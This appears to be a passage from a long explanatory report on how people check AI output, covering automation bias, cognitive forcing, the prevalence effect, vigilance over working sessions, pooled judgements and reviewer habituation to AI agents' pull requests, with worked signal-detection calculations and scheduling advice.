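Doctors used checklists and deliberate pauses to interrupt snap diagnoses before anyone applied the idea, known as cognitive forcing, to AI. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three cognitive forcing methods on people receiving AI advice. The 199 participants, recruited online, were shown photographs of meals and asked to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to replace 75% of the time.

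Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to judge first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. A further group had no AI. These are the shares who picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| Judging first, clicking or waiting | 27% | 57% |

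Cognitive forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost to wrong suggestions, but it didn't improve accuracy overall, so people must have done slightly worse when the AI was right. Calculated from the averages, their accuracy in those cases was about 67%, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately.

With these figures, forcing would improve accuracy when the tool is wrong more than about one time in five. If the tool were wrong half the time, people would get 47% right with forcing and 40% without it, and 40% is slightly worse than having no AI. If it were wrong one time in a hundred, they would get 67% right with forcing and 71% without. These estimates are rough because they assume that people behave the same way at every error rate, and because the five-point loss is small enough to be noise.

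Buçinca and colleagues found no detectable difference between the three forcing designs. A few dozen people used each, so they could have missed a real difference, but their experiment provides no evidence that judging first works better than a 30-second wait. Forcing also helped participants who enjoy mental effort more than it helped the rest. When the AI was wrong, the share who got both the ingredient and its replacement right rose from 2% to 11% in the first group and from 3% to 6% in the second, though the smaller rise could be chance.

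Forcing helped with meals but judging first didn't help with heart sounds, perhaps partly because only the meal AI gave people a way to find its mistakes. Its explanation of each meal listed the ingredients it had recognised, and when it was wrong, the main source of carbohydrates was missing from the list. A participant who had already picked out the rice could see that the AI had missed it. The heart-sound AI gave only "normal" or "abnormal", so a listener who disagreed could replay the recording but couldn't find out where the AI had gone wrong.

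In their study of skin conditions, Xu and colleagues also tested whether it matters when people see the AI's advice. Half the participants judged first and then saw the AI's suggestion. The other half saw the suggestion with the photograph, then made a final decision with the suggestion hidden. Final accuracy was the same in either order, both for the public and for the doctors.

The researchers nevertheless recommend judging first, because seeing the AI's answer first raised the share of "deferential" participants, those who got nothing right when the AI was wrong. The share rose by an average of 8 percentage points among the public, though this increase was no longer statistically significant after adjustment, and by 19 points among doctors who read a language model's explanation. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Columbia DBMI's account of the version published in *Nature Medicine*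 in August 2026, says the order mattered almost as much as who was judging.

The preprint's figures don't support such a strong statement. The study divided 153 doctors among eight combinations of order and explanation, or about 19 in each, so 19 percentage points is three or four doctors. The measure of deference is also crude. The AI was wrong in only two or three of each doctor's cases. A doctor of average ability who ignored it would still have got all of those cases wrong about three times in four, and so would have counted as deferential.

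Recording an answer also doesn't oblige anyone to keep it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathology experts moved from their own baseline assessments towards an AI's:

weight given to the AI = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

The average weight was 0.51, so an expert who started at 40% and saw an AI's estimate of 60% would typically end up near 50%. Under time pressure the experts moved further. Going halfway is a good policy if the expert and the AI are equally accurate. More generally, if their errors are independent and lean neither way, the best weight is

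(expert's typical error)² ÷ [(expert's typical error)² + (AI's typical error)²]

If the AI's typical error is twice the expert's, the best weight to give its estimate is 0.2. An expert who moves halfway toward every AI estimate will therefore rely too much on a poor tool and too little on an excellent one. Experts can't learn which kind of tool they have just by judging first.

Judging first is most useful, then, when checkers can form a sound opinion unaided, know roughly how often the tool is wrong, and can investigate a disagreement. The organisation can tell them the error rate it has measured on its own work, and may also be able to direct their attention to the doubtful answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a follow-up to the Pakistani trial, in which 72 trained doctors used recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, half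 of which were wrong. Some doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light rating each recommendation, and they scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so we can't tell which of them helped.

Checkers should also be able to record that they don't know. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants said they didn't know 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. Offering money for accuracy raised the rate with AI advice to only 7%, although it made people override the AI more often. A checker who has written "I don't know" before seeing a confident answer at least has a reminder that the confidence came from the tool.

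The main drawback of judging first is the time it takes. Classifying a heart sound twice takes little longer than classifying it once, but judging first in full for a drafted report would mean writing the report, so the tool would save no time. A checker could instead write down only the most important figures or conclusions before opening the draft, as the Alderwick officer did with the list of what a councillor would want to know. Judging first may also help people keep their skills, which could justify it even where it catches no extra errors.

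An organisation can also pool the recorded answers. With only ten recordings, one listener can't tell whether four or five disagreements instead of three are due to a fault or to chance. Over 100 recordings, though, listeners who are right 75% of the time should disagree with a 90% accurate AI about 30 times, give or take nine, and about 45 times if its accuracy drops to 60%. Someone who counts the disagreements across a whole department could spot a fault like the one in the heart-sound experiment, even if every listener ended up accepting the AI's answers.

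## What checkers miss when errors are common and when they are rare

A good workplace tool makes far fewer mistakes than the AI in most of the experiments described so far. That makes each mistake harder to catch, because people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect.

### The evidence

Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969), in *SIGNAL PROBABILITY AND VIGILANCE*, tested people on a 40-minute visual task. A row of six disks appeared every two seconds, and the signal was a row with one disk slightly larger than the rest. Signals made up 2%, 6%, 18%, 24% or 36% of the rows, with a separate group of people for each rate. When signals were more common, people detected a larger share of them but also made more false reports. Their ability to tell signals from ordinary rows (d′) seemed unaffected, but they used a stricter criterion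 when signals were rare, demanding more evidence before reporting one.

Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in their review, *The vigilance decrement*, that detections and false alarms both rose as signal probability increased. This means people demanded less evidence before reporting a signal, so their criterion became more liberal. The review states the reverse, that the criterion went "from liberal to conservative as signal probability increased".

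The effect persists when people have more than two seconds per item, as checkers usually do. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner let people search simulated baggage scans for as long as they liked. People missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when one in a hundred did.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target was 1.8 standard deviations stricter on average (95% interval 1.5 to 2.1), while their sensitivity showed no reliable change. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. There was no reliable difference between novices and professionals.

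The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every item whether they had been right. When targets are rare, most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Office checkers seldom get such feedback, so their shift may be smaller than the laboratory results suggest. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and widened their idea of what counted as a target. A checker who sees few serious errors might likewise start marking trivial ones.

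Still, the effect seems to occur in at least one real workplace. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 test mammograms to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Half showed cancer, but they were spread out enough that cancers made up only about 1% of the workload. The radiologists missed 30% of the test cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one laboratory session and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that their department had missed in the clinic.

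False positives were 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. The radiologists also knew that the laboratory session was an experiment, so the two settings differed in more than the share of cancers. But they presumably had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they thought the patients were real.

### Why a sensible checker misses more

To make as many correct decisions as possible, a checker should become less suspicious as errors become rarer. The signal detection model from the opening example shows how much less.

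Measure the evidence from the midpoint between correct and wrong items, so that correct items average −d′/2 and wrong ones +d′/2, each with a standard deviation of 1. Evidence of strength x is then e^(d′x) times as likely to come from a wrong item as from a correct one. If p is the error rate, the odds that the item is wrong are

p ÷ (1 − p) × e^(d′x)

If a missed error and a false alarm are equally bad, the checker should mark the item when these odds exceed 1. Taking logarithms gives the best criterion:

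criterion = ln((1 − p) ÷ p) ÷ d′

For a checker with a d′ of 1.5, this criterion is 0 when half the items are wrong and 1.96 when 5% are. The results for 1,000 items are:

| Items wrong | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Escaped errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 23% | 113 | 113 |
| 20% | 43% | 5% | 114 | 38 |
| 5% | 11% | 0.3% | 44 | 3 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.007% | 10 | 0 |

Replacing a tool that is wrong half the time with one that is wrong a fifth of the time doesn't reduce the number of errors the checker misses. The checker makes fewer mistakes overall, but only because they raise fewer false alarms. The number of missed errors falls only when the tool's error rate drops further, and by then the checker catches hardly any of the errors that remain.

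If a missed error is k times as bad as a false alarm, the best criterion becomes

criterion = ln((1 − p) ÷ (p × k)) ÷ d′

With k at 10, the same checker should be much more suspicious:

| Items wrong | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Escaped errors | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99% | 78% | 6 | 392 |
| 20% | 91% | 44% | 17 | 356 |
| 5% | 63% | 12% | 19 | 113 |
| 1% | 22% | 1% | 8 | 11 |

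When half the items are wrong, the checker misses only 6 errors but has to mark 886 of the 1,000 items to do so. An organisation that had to investigate all 886 would do better without the tool. When 5% are wrong, the checker marks only about 145 items but misses three times as many errors. A better tool can therefore leave more errors in the finished work, even though the checker is striking the best balance between missed errors and false alarms.

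This also complicates the advice to tell checkers how often the tool is wrong. A checker told only that the error rate is 5% has good reason to let most errors pass, so the organisation should also say how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

The radiologists' results suggest that people already allow for this to some extent. Cancers were present in about 1% of cases. At that rate, someone with a d′ of 1.5 who cared only about the number of right decisions would have caught about one in a hundred of the cancers. The radiologists caught 70%, presumably because missing a cancer is much worse than calling a healthy woman back.

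### Pooling several people's judgements

A majority vote among several checkers can miss more rare errors than a single checker does. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) show this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. They reanalysed an experiment in which students classified pictures of white blood cells as cancerous "blasts" or harmless cells. The students knew in advance what share of each set would be blasts. When the share was 10%, individual students missed 51.1% of the blasts, and majority votes of seven missed even more.

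Majority voting strengthens whichever answer people already lean towards. If seven people each have a 60% chance of catching an error, and their mistakes are independent, the majority catches it 71% of the time. If each has a 40% chance, the majority catches it only 29% of the time. In the same data, voting did reduce misses when blasts made up at least 25% of the pictures.

The researchers then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. A third of the images had known answers, and participants found out after each of these whether they had been right. The researchers randomly varied whether blasts made up 20% or 50% of the known images, and whether participants gave yes-or-no answers or probabilities. Blasts made up 20% of the unlabelled images in every condition.

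When 20% of the cells in the feedback were blasts, individuals missed 35% to 40% of the blasts and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the other cells. These rates give a d′ of about 1.5, as in the tables, and a criterion of about +0.4. Prizes for the people answering yes or no depended only on accuracy, so their best criterion was +0.92, at which they would have missed 57% of the blasts. They had moved towards "no", but less than half as far as would have maximised their scores.

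When half the known images were blasts, people missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms on the unlabelled images too, although the share of blasts among the unlabelled images hadn't changed. So checkers' idea of how common errors are depends partly on the examples the organisation uses for feedback.

Pooling helped more here than it had with the students. With 20% blasts in the feedback, combining nine yes-or-no answers lowered the miss rate to 28%. Combining nine probabilities lowered it much further, because a hesitant "no" then counted for less than a confident one.

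The largest improvement came from correcting the pooled probabilities. Epping and colleagues used the formula

ln(f ÷ (1 − f)) = a × ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) + b

where s is the stated probability, f is the corrected one, and a and b are the values that best fit the images with known answers. They first corrected each person's probabilities separately, which raised individual misses to about 58% and cut false alarms to about 3%. This looks like a failure, but it is close to what the criterion formula recommends when both mistakes cost the same (57% and 5%). Averaging nine of these corrected judgements still left about 55% of the blasts undetected.

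A second correction, this time to the averages, cut misses to about 9% and left false alarms at about 3%. The averages had been far too low, since about three quarters of the images with an average between 29% and 43% were blasts.

This example shows why averages come out too low. Suppose that 20% of cells are blasts, and two people working independently each see evidence that raises the chance that a particular cell is a blast from 20% to 40%. Together, their evidence raises it to 64%, but the average of their answers is still 40%. People looking at the same picture aren't fully independent, so the real figure would be lower than 64%, but the average still understates what they collectively know.

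The experiment covered one task with two possible answers, and the participants had chosen to compete for prizes. Few organisations can collect nine opinions on every claim in a report. The method suits organisations that make many similar decisions, such as flagging suspicious payments, and already have cases with known answers. A team with only two or three checkers can still ask them for probabilities instead of verdicts, and recheck any item that more than one of them puts at 30% or 40%.

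A second reader is a cheaper version of the same idea, but the evidence for it is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a 2007 study by Wolfe's team in which two people tended to miss the same targets. A later study by other researchers found that a second reader did reduce misses.

### Adding known errors to the queue

An organisation can also make errors less rare by mixing known ones into the work, which researchers call enriching the queue. Wolfe's team tried this in 2007 with simulated baggage scans. They took 1,000 bags, 2% of which contained a target, and inserted ten bursts of 40 bags in which half the bags contained one. They gave feedback only during the bursts. People did not miss a larger share of targets in the ordinary bags than in the bursts, but they raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same.

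According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only this one of the team's seven remedies helped people find more of the rare targets. Forcing people to slow down didn't work. Chen and Howe note that the benefit of a burst fades within a few dozen items.

Chen and Howe therefore tested a way to show people targets more often. Under the usual method, double reading, two people examined every image and a third settled disagreements. Under the alternative, one person examined each image, and the time saved was spent on extra images that always contained a target, which raised the overall share of targets from 4% to 44%. Participants were told about the extra images, since a hospital couldn't deceive its radiologists. In the more realistic of two experiments, which used blurred ovals as tumours, people caught more targets and raised more false alarms than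 under double reading, but were about as good at telling images with targets from those without. Chen and Howe decided not to recommend a clinical trial.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. Students searched for a rare T or O among similar letters, with 50 known targets scattered among 150 ordinary displays. In one of the experiments, adding the known targets raised the share of rare targets students found from 68.7% to 74.4%, with almost no false alarms. False alarms were unlikely because the target was easy to recognise once someone looked at it, which may not be true of a doubtful claim in a report.

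The benefit also depended on what the researchers planted. When every known target was a T, the students got better at finding Ts but not Os. Eye tracking in another experiment showed that they looked first at letters resembling the target they had seen most often. If an organisation plants only false references, its checkers may get better at spotting those but keep missing stale figures.

When errors are rare overall, some kinds can be much rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92% of the forbidden items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Planted errors should therefore include the rare kinds that would do the most harm.

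The criterion formula gives a rough idea of the trade-off. Suppose a checker with a d′ of 1.5 reviews 1,000 items, of which 5% are wrong, and treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Planting 188 known errors raises the share of wrong items to 20%. If the checker adjusts fully, they catch 22 real errors instead of 6 but raise 45 false alarms instead of 3. Each extra catch brings two to three more false alarms and about 12 planted errors to review. Raising the share to 50% would take 900 planted errors. The organisation must also remove every planted error before anyone uses the work.

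In theory, an organisation could produce the same shift without planting errors by persuading the checker that a missed error is nearly five times as bad as a false alarm. Planting errors makes sense mainly when instructions don't change what checkers do, or when the organisation also wants to use the planted errors as a test.

Better evidence helps more than either, because it raises d′ and so makes the criterion matter less. If looking up each claim gave the checker a d′ of 4, even someone who treated missed errors and false alarms as equally bad would catch 98% of errors when half the claims were wrong and 90% when 5% were. In the 1,000 items above, that 90% is 45 of the 50 errors, with 3 false alarms. The checker would still have to look up every claim, including the 950 correct ones.

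## Keeping attention through a working session

Looking up a thousand claims takes days, and nobody stays equally alert throughout. People who watch for occasional signals usually start to miss more of them within the first hour, and sometimes within minutes. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. They have studied it mostly with tasks much duller than reading, so only some of the findings help in planning a checker's day.

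### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen used radar to search for German submarines. According to the book *Workload Transition*, the operators were well trained and motivated, but they missed more signals as a watch went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

*Mackworth's clock is still ticking* (Shalev, 2022) describes a test Mackworth published in 1948. People watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white surface in equal steps, one a second, and had to report when it occasionally jumped two steps at once. Accounts differ on whether there were 12 double jumps every 20 minutes or every half hour, but they made up no more than 1% of the movements in either case. Over a two-hour watch, people missed many more double jumps after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low until the end.

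Mackworth also tried several remedies. People who took a half-hour break after the first half hour recovered completely. Waiting for telephone instructions while they watched made others worse overall, but they improved sharply when a message arrived after an hour. Klein and Feltmate report that telling people how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decline.

In one version of the test, Mackworth told people to be on high alert and expect more signals while a second display showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, but they did no better. The telephone message also encouraged people to try harder, and it did help. It may have worked because it broke the monotony, or because encouragement helps when it comes in the middle of a watch. Neither explanation is a reason to rely on telling checkers at the start of the day to stay alert.

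Much shorter interruptions can help too. Klein and Feltmate describe a later experiment in which people watched a similar clock and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Without interruptions, they caught fewer double jumps and reacted more slowly to the light as time went on. Interruptions of 30 seconds every five minutes greatly reduced both effects.

### What declines

People may catch fewer signals over time because their sensitivity falls or because their criterion becomes stricter. In 1963, researchers began publishing vigilance studies that tried to separate these two causes, and they disagreed from the start.

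Broadbent and Gregory concluded that people's criterion for reporting a signal became stricter during a watch while their sensitivity stayed the same. Oddly, the share of signals people caught in that study didn't fall. But they again found no loss of sensitivity two years later, using a slightly brighter flash as the signal. Jane Mackworth and Taylor had people watch a steadily moving clock hand and report brief pauses. Sensitivity fell, even in a version where people had to choose between alternatives, which made their criterion irrelevant. Jerison and Pickett suggested that people sometimes stop looking at the display altogether.

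When people catch fewer errors, false alarms should help show whether they have adopted a stricter criterion, which lowers false alarms, or lost sensitivity, which raises them. But in most vigilance tasks people raise almost no false alarms, so the rate has little room to fall. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate* that a stricter criterion then looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

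Suppose a checker has a sensitivity (d′) of 4 and sees 100 correct items in each half of a session. In the second half, the checker's criterion rises from 0.8 to 1.3, so the catch rate falls from 88% to 76%. The expected number of false alarms falls from 0.26 to 0.05, so most such checkers will raise none in either half. With the standard correction for zero counts, their estimated d′ is 3.8 in the first half and 3.3 in the second, so they seem to have lost sensitivity even though only their criterion changed.

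Lapses of attention cause a similar problem. In the opening example, the checker who read only half the claims had a lower d′ and a stricter criterion than the even-handed checker, but judged the claims they did read just as well.

Part of the early disagreement may come from how quickly the items appeared, which researchers call the event rate. When Jane Mackworth later used brighter flashes as signals, sensitivity fell if the ordinary flashes came quickly but not if they came slowly. In 1979, Parasuraman reviewed the experiments and concluded that sensitivity fell only when items came quickly and people had to compare each one with a standard from memory.

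He tested this with sounds. Some people listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, while others had to remember the usual loudness of a tone and listen for a slightly louder one. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute for 45 minutes. Catches and false alarms fell in every group, but d′ fell only for people who had to remember the usual loudness and heard 30 sounds a minute.

This rule didn't hold up well. In 1995, See and colleagues pooled 138 conditions from 42 newer studies and found that measured sensitivity fell in the great majority, including many slow tasks. Thomson and colleagues then argued that in modern, shorter tasks such losses could come from too few false alarms. They asked people to watch a stream of words for four-legged animals. For some participants, a few of the other words named animals without four legs, which were similar enough to cause false alarms. When they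 compared only these words with the targets, participants' criterion became stricter over time but their sensitivity didn't fall.

Newer methods can separate lapses of attention from the other two causes, a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity, by varying how obvious the signals are. Someone who misses even an obvious signal probably wasn't paying attention. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first study to use this method found all three. Later studies found reliable evidence only for a stricter criterion and more lapses.

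Klein and Feltmate conclude that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact of few false alarms or of lapses, but that it should not be dismissed in every task. They want researchers to re-examine which tasks cause a real loss, using better methods. This matters in practice because the remedies are likely to differ. Reminding checkers how serious a missed error can be might correct a criterion that has become too strict, but it won't help if they have stopped reading.

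### Why attention fades

According to the depletion theory, monitoring uses up a limited mental resource that only rest restores. Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people's performance declines faster on more demanding tasks, and faster still when they are short of sleep. Other researchers think the task is too boring to hold people's attention, which drifts to their own thoughts. This fits findings that people report more mind-wandering as a task goes on and do better when it is more varied or engaging. One study found no decline when the task was neither too easy nor too hard, but later studies haven't always replicated this.

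Some theories combine these ideas. In one, people's mental capacity stays the same, but they gradually lose the control needed to keep it on the task. In another, they unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing against the chance to do something more rewarding.

Expectations may also contribute. People often begin by expecting too many signals, then report fewer as they learn how rare the signals are. Craig found strong support for this in the results of 30 published studies. This would explain why people adopt a stricter criterion for reporting a signal, but not why their attention lapses. Klein and Feltmate think each explanation is partly true and several usually apply at once.

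Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026), in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*, tested the depletion theory. They reasoned that if a resource runs out, telling people their scores might make them try harder throughout, but it shouldn't slow their decline unless they also get more rest. Students watched characters flash up about once a second and pressed a key for each zero, but not for a D or a backward D. After every 90 characters, everyone had a ten-second pause, during which half the students saw their accuracy on the block they had just finished and the others saw only a countdown.

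In the first experiment, 595 students did this for nine minutes. To measure the decline, the researchers divided the average change in d′ between the first and last blocks by the standard deviation of the individual changes. Without feedback, d′ fell by 0.60 on this measure, a large drop. With feedback, it hardly changed. But the feedback group improved after seeing their first score, which hid a later decline. From the second block to the last, d′ fell by 0.27 with feedback and 0.50 without it.

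The second experiment had 99 students and lasted 18 minutes. Sensitivity fell by 1.09 without feedback and 0.40 with it. In the third, with 281 students at a more selective university, feedback made no detectable difference. These students did better at the task and scored higher on reasoning tests. Robison and colleagues found that feedback had helped students with low reasoning scores most and those with the highest scores hardly at all. But they made this comparison only after the third experiment had given an unexpected result, and that experiment also took place at a different university and in a different laboratory.

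Both groups had the same pauses, so extra rest can't explain the benefit in the first two experiments. This is evidence that depletion isn't the whole explanation. How feedback works is less clear. In the third experiment, feedback had no effect on performance, and students who received it reported no more motivation than the others. Earlier researchers found that even false feedback can help, so people may benefit partly from being prompted to think about how they are doing.

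### From clocks to AI text

Hancock, a critic of this research, argues that the decline in vigilance over time is largely a product of the laboratory, where researchers impose a dull watch on people who wouldn't have chosen it. Hemmerich and colleagues disagree, because studies of automated driving, surveillance and military monitoring have found similar declines. But they also cite a study of people reading mammograms in which sensitivity did not fall over time, and suggest the high stakes kept readers attentive.

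How well people keep their attention may also depend on whether they wait for something to happen, as a driver or guard does, or examine one item after another, as someone reading mammograms does. A compliance officer who approves a stream of mostly correct transactions is closer to the driver, while an editor who verifies a report claim by claim is closer to the mammogram reader.

Claims in a text also stay on the page, so a reader whose mind wanders can go back and reread the paragraph, whereas anyone who looks away during a double jump misses it. Broadbent reviewed the research in 1971 and concluded that people's detections don't decline when the signals remain visible.

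Most checkers can also choose their own pace, which Hemmerich and colleagues say can improve performance. But a tired checker may speed up and so find fewer errors.

Checking facts also takes thought, and experiments on tasks that require thinking have given inconsistent results. In 1984, Warm and colleagues showed people pairs of digits and asked them to report certain pairs. Over time, people caught fewer of these pairs when the rule for identifying them was simple and more when it was more complicated, but later experiments did not reproduce the improvement.

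In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley designed a task closer to office work. Participants imagined they were monitoring a computer network for attacks. Every 1.5 seconds they saw four three-digit numbers and judged whether the set as a whole looked more like normal activity (usually below 500) or malicious activity (usually above 500). A fifth of the sets were malicious. They analysed results from 180 people, who did the task online for 12 minutes.

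The share of attacks people caught fell by only one percentage point between the first and last four minutes (95% interval from a fall of 2.5 points to a rise of 0.6). Using a model, the researchers estimated that lapses rose from 5% to 7% of the sets, but that people also became slightly better at judging the sets they attended to, which partly offset the lapses.

People's criterion did not become stricter, unlike in most vigilance studies. Gyles and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had a number, 500, to remember and compare with. A checker with a written rule, such as "mark any figure that differs from the source by more than 1%", might keep a steadier criterion than one who marks whatever seems wrong, though the participants in this experiment did not check text.

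Attention can still decline during a task that requires thinking. In an experiment by Claypoole and colleagues, which also used digits, the share of signals people caught fell by about 35 percentage points between the first six minutes and the second. Signals made up no more than 2% of the items, and Gyles and colleagues think this is one likely reason why the two results differ. If so, a tool that is wrong half the time may cause less of a decline than one that is rarely wrong.

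In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (Tabach, 2026), 251 people read pairs of short opinion pieces about remote work and chose the one "written by a human". Both writers could use the same chatbot, but only one had been warned that an AI detector would scan the result. Judges chose the unwarned writer's piece in 45.9% of the pairs they read early, 45.7% of those in the middle and 46.0% of those at the end. Tabach concludes that there was no clear fatigue effect.

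This is weak evidence about a working day. The judges read about eight pairs each on average, and in most cases looked only at 150-word previews. They were also judging who had written the text, not whether it was accurate, and usually both pieces had some AI help. A checker could become worse at spotting a wrong date without getting worse at judging which writing sounds human.

None of these experiments had people check the facts in a text for hours, so applying their results to that kind of work is extrapolation. There is more reason to expect a decline in someone watching a stream of items than in someone looking up claims.

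### A working schedule

The table gives a reasonable starting point for a schedule and shows how much of it goes beyond the evidence.

| Schedule | Closest evidence | What is extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| Watch a mostly correct stream for up to 30 minutes at a time | People watching Mackworth's clock missed more after the first half hour | That transactions or documents affect people as a clock does |
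| Verify claims against sources for up to an hour at a time | Declines seem smaller when people set their own pace and signals stay visible | The one-hour limit |
| Take at least five minutes off between sessions | A 30-minute break restored performance, and 30-second interruptions every five minutes reduced the decline | The five minutes |
| Give checkers a score after each session | Scores about every minute and a half slowed the decline in two of three experiments | That less frequent scores on real work have the same effect |
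| Require a written entry for every item | One man who counted the clock's clicks kept up his score | That keeping a record helps checkers stay attentive |

A break doesn't have to restore much attention to be worth the time. Suppose, for illustration, that without one a checker's catch rate would be ten percentage points lower over the next half hour. In the earlier example, where a missed error leads to ten hours of later work and a repair takes ten minutes, the checker spends about 20 minutes on each draft from a tool that is wrong half the time. The lower catch rate would add about 43 minutes of later work on average for that half hour of checking. If only 5% of the drafts contain an error, the checker spends about 9 minutes on each, and the lower rate would add about 10 minutes. A five-minute break would therefore save as much time as it takes if it prevented an eighth of the added work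 with the first tool or half of it with the second.

It isn't clear whether other work counts as a break. If checking uses up a mental resource, only rest will restore it, but if boredom is the problem, an hour of writing or phone calls might work as well as rest. An organisation that can't schedule long breaks could alternate checking with a different kind of work and measure whether people still catch as many errors.

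To give useful scores, the organisation has to know some of the right answers, from planted errors or a later audit. Robison and colleagues used the catch rate minus the false-alarm rate, which people can't raise by marking everything. If no answers are available, checkers can estimate their own score at the end of each session. Robison and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people's performance declined less when they rated it themselves, much as it did when they received real feedback. That experiment measured reaction times, so applying its result to checking is another extrapolation.

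The best argument for giving checkers something active to do is the psychologist Brian Shackel's performance on the Mackworth clock test. In 1952 he took the test on several nights in a row without sleep, and his results didn't get worse. Gizmodo's *How One Man Beat The Mackworth Clock* explains that he paced the room and counted the clicks. Once, after counting 25, he saw that the pointer had moved one space too far, so he pressed the button. The test allowed 15 seconds to respond, and he was usually in time.

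Shackel had switched from trying to notice the jump itself to comparing two numbers. A checker can similarly write the figure from the source next to the figure in the draft, as the Alderwick officer did. A tired reader may pass over "£340,000" but will probably notice the mistake after writing "£390,000" beside it. The method is slow, and it works only if the checker opens the right source every time. The evidence about attention also comes from just one unusually determined man.

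An organisation can find out whether its sessions are too long by recording when each checker decides on each claim. If the claims come in random order, the share a checker marks as wrong should stay about the same throughout a session. A fall suggests that the checker needs more evidence before marking a claim as wrong, or is having more lapses in attention, but doesn't show which. With a tool that is wrong half the time, an even-handed checker would mark 50% of claims as wrong, but only 40% if they began passing a fifth of claims unread. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change, the organisation would need about 400 claims from the start of sessions and 400 from the end.

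With a tool that is wrong once in a hundred, the same lapse would lower the share from 20.6% to 16.5%, and the organisation would need about 1,400 claims from each part, which it can pool over several weeks. If the share falls towards the end of sessions, the sessions should be shorter. If the share stays steady and the checker isn't spending less time on each claim, the organisation can try longer sessions.

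## What months of checking do to scrutiny and skill

Shorter sessions and regular breaks can't prevent changes that build up over months. Checkers may look less closely because earlier items were fine, or because too many are waiting. They may also become less able to judge an item on their own, because the tool now does the work that kept them in practice. A checker could start looking closely again right away, but would need retraining to regain lost skill.

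### Do checkers look less closely?

The best records come from software. AI coding agents, programs that write and change code with little supervision, submit their work as "pull requests", which a person reviews before the change goes into a project. The website GitHub keeps a public log of these reviews. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used such logs from 2025 to follow 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months.

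| | Early | Late | Periods compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 30.1% | 36.8% | Each person's earlier and later reviews |
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
| Median hours from submission to review | 3.9 | 13.5 | Each person's earlier and later reviews |

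The 6.7-point rise is the safer figure for approvals, because the busiest reviewers may account for most of the last tenth. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving and 28% became less so.

Approving more AI-written code is sensible if the code has improved. All the agents were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They did rule out some other explanations. The typical pull request didn't get smaller, and reviewers didn't become more lenient in general, since approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. But the same pattern would appear if only the AI's code had improved.

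A better argument against improved code as the explanation is that approvals followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the date. Better code should raise approvals among new and experienced reviewers alike. The researchers found that 65% of reviewers approved more as they gained experience, after controlling for the date, while only 46% approved more as time passed, after controlling for experience. But these effects are hard to separate because each reviewer's experience grows with time, and the typical reviewer supplied only 17 reviews. Reviewers may also have learned which tasks to give an agent, which would improve the code they saw without making them less careful.

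Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is habituation under a growing workload, with reviewers getting used to acceptable code and beginning to approve by reflex. Their main evidence is that people whose approval rate rose by more than ten points left about half a comment fewer per review, while people whose rate stayed steady commented as much as before. But fewer comments don't necessarily mean less careful reading, because better code gives reviewers fewer problems to raise. The longer wait isn't evidence of more careful reading, because it includes time in the queue. It is also weak evidence that overwork led to approvals, since wait times and approvals were barely related.

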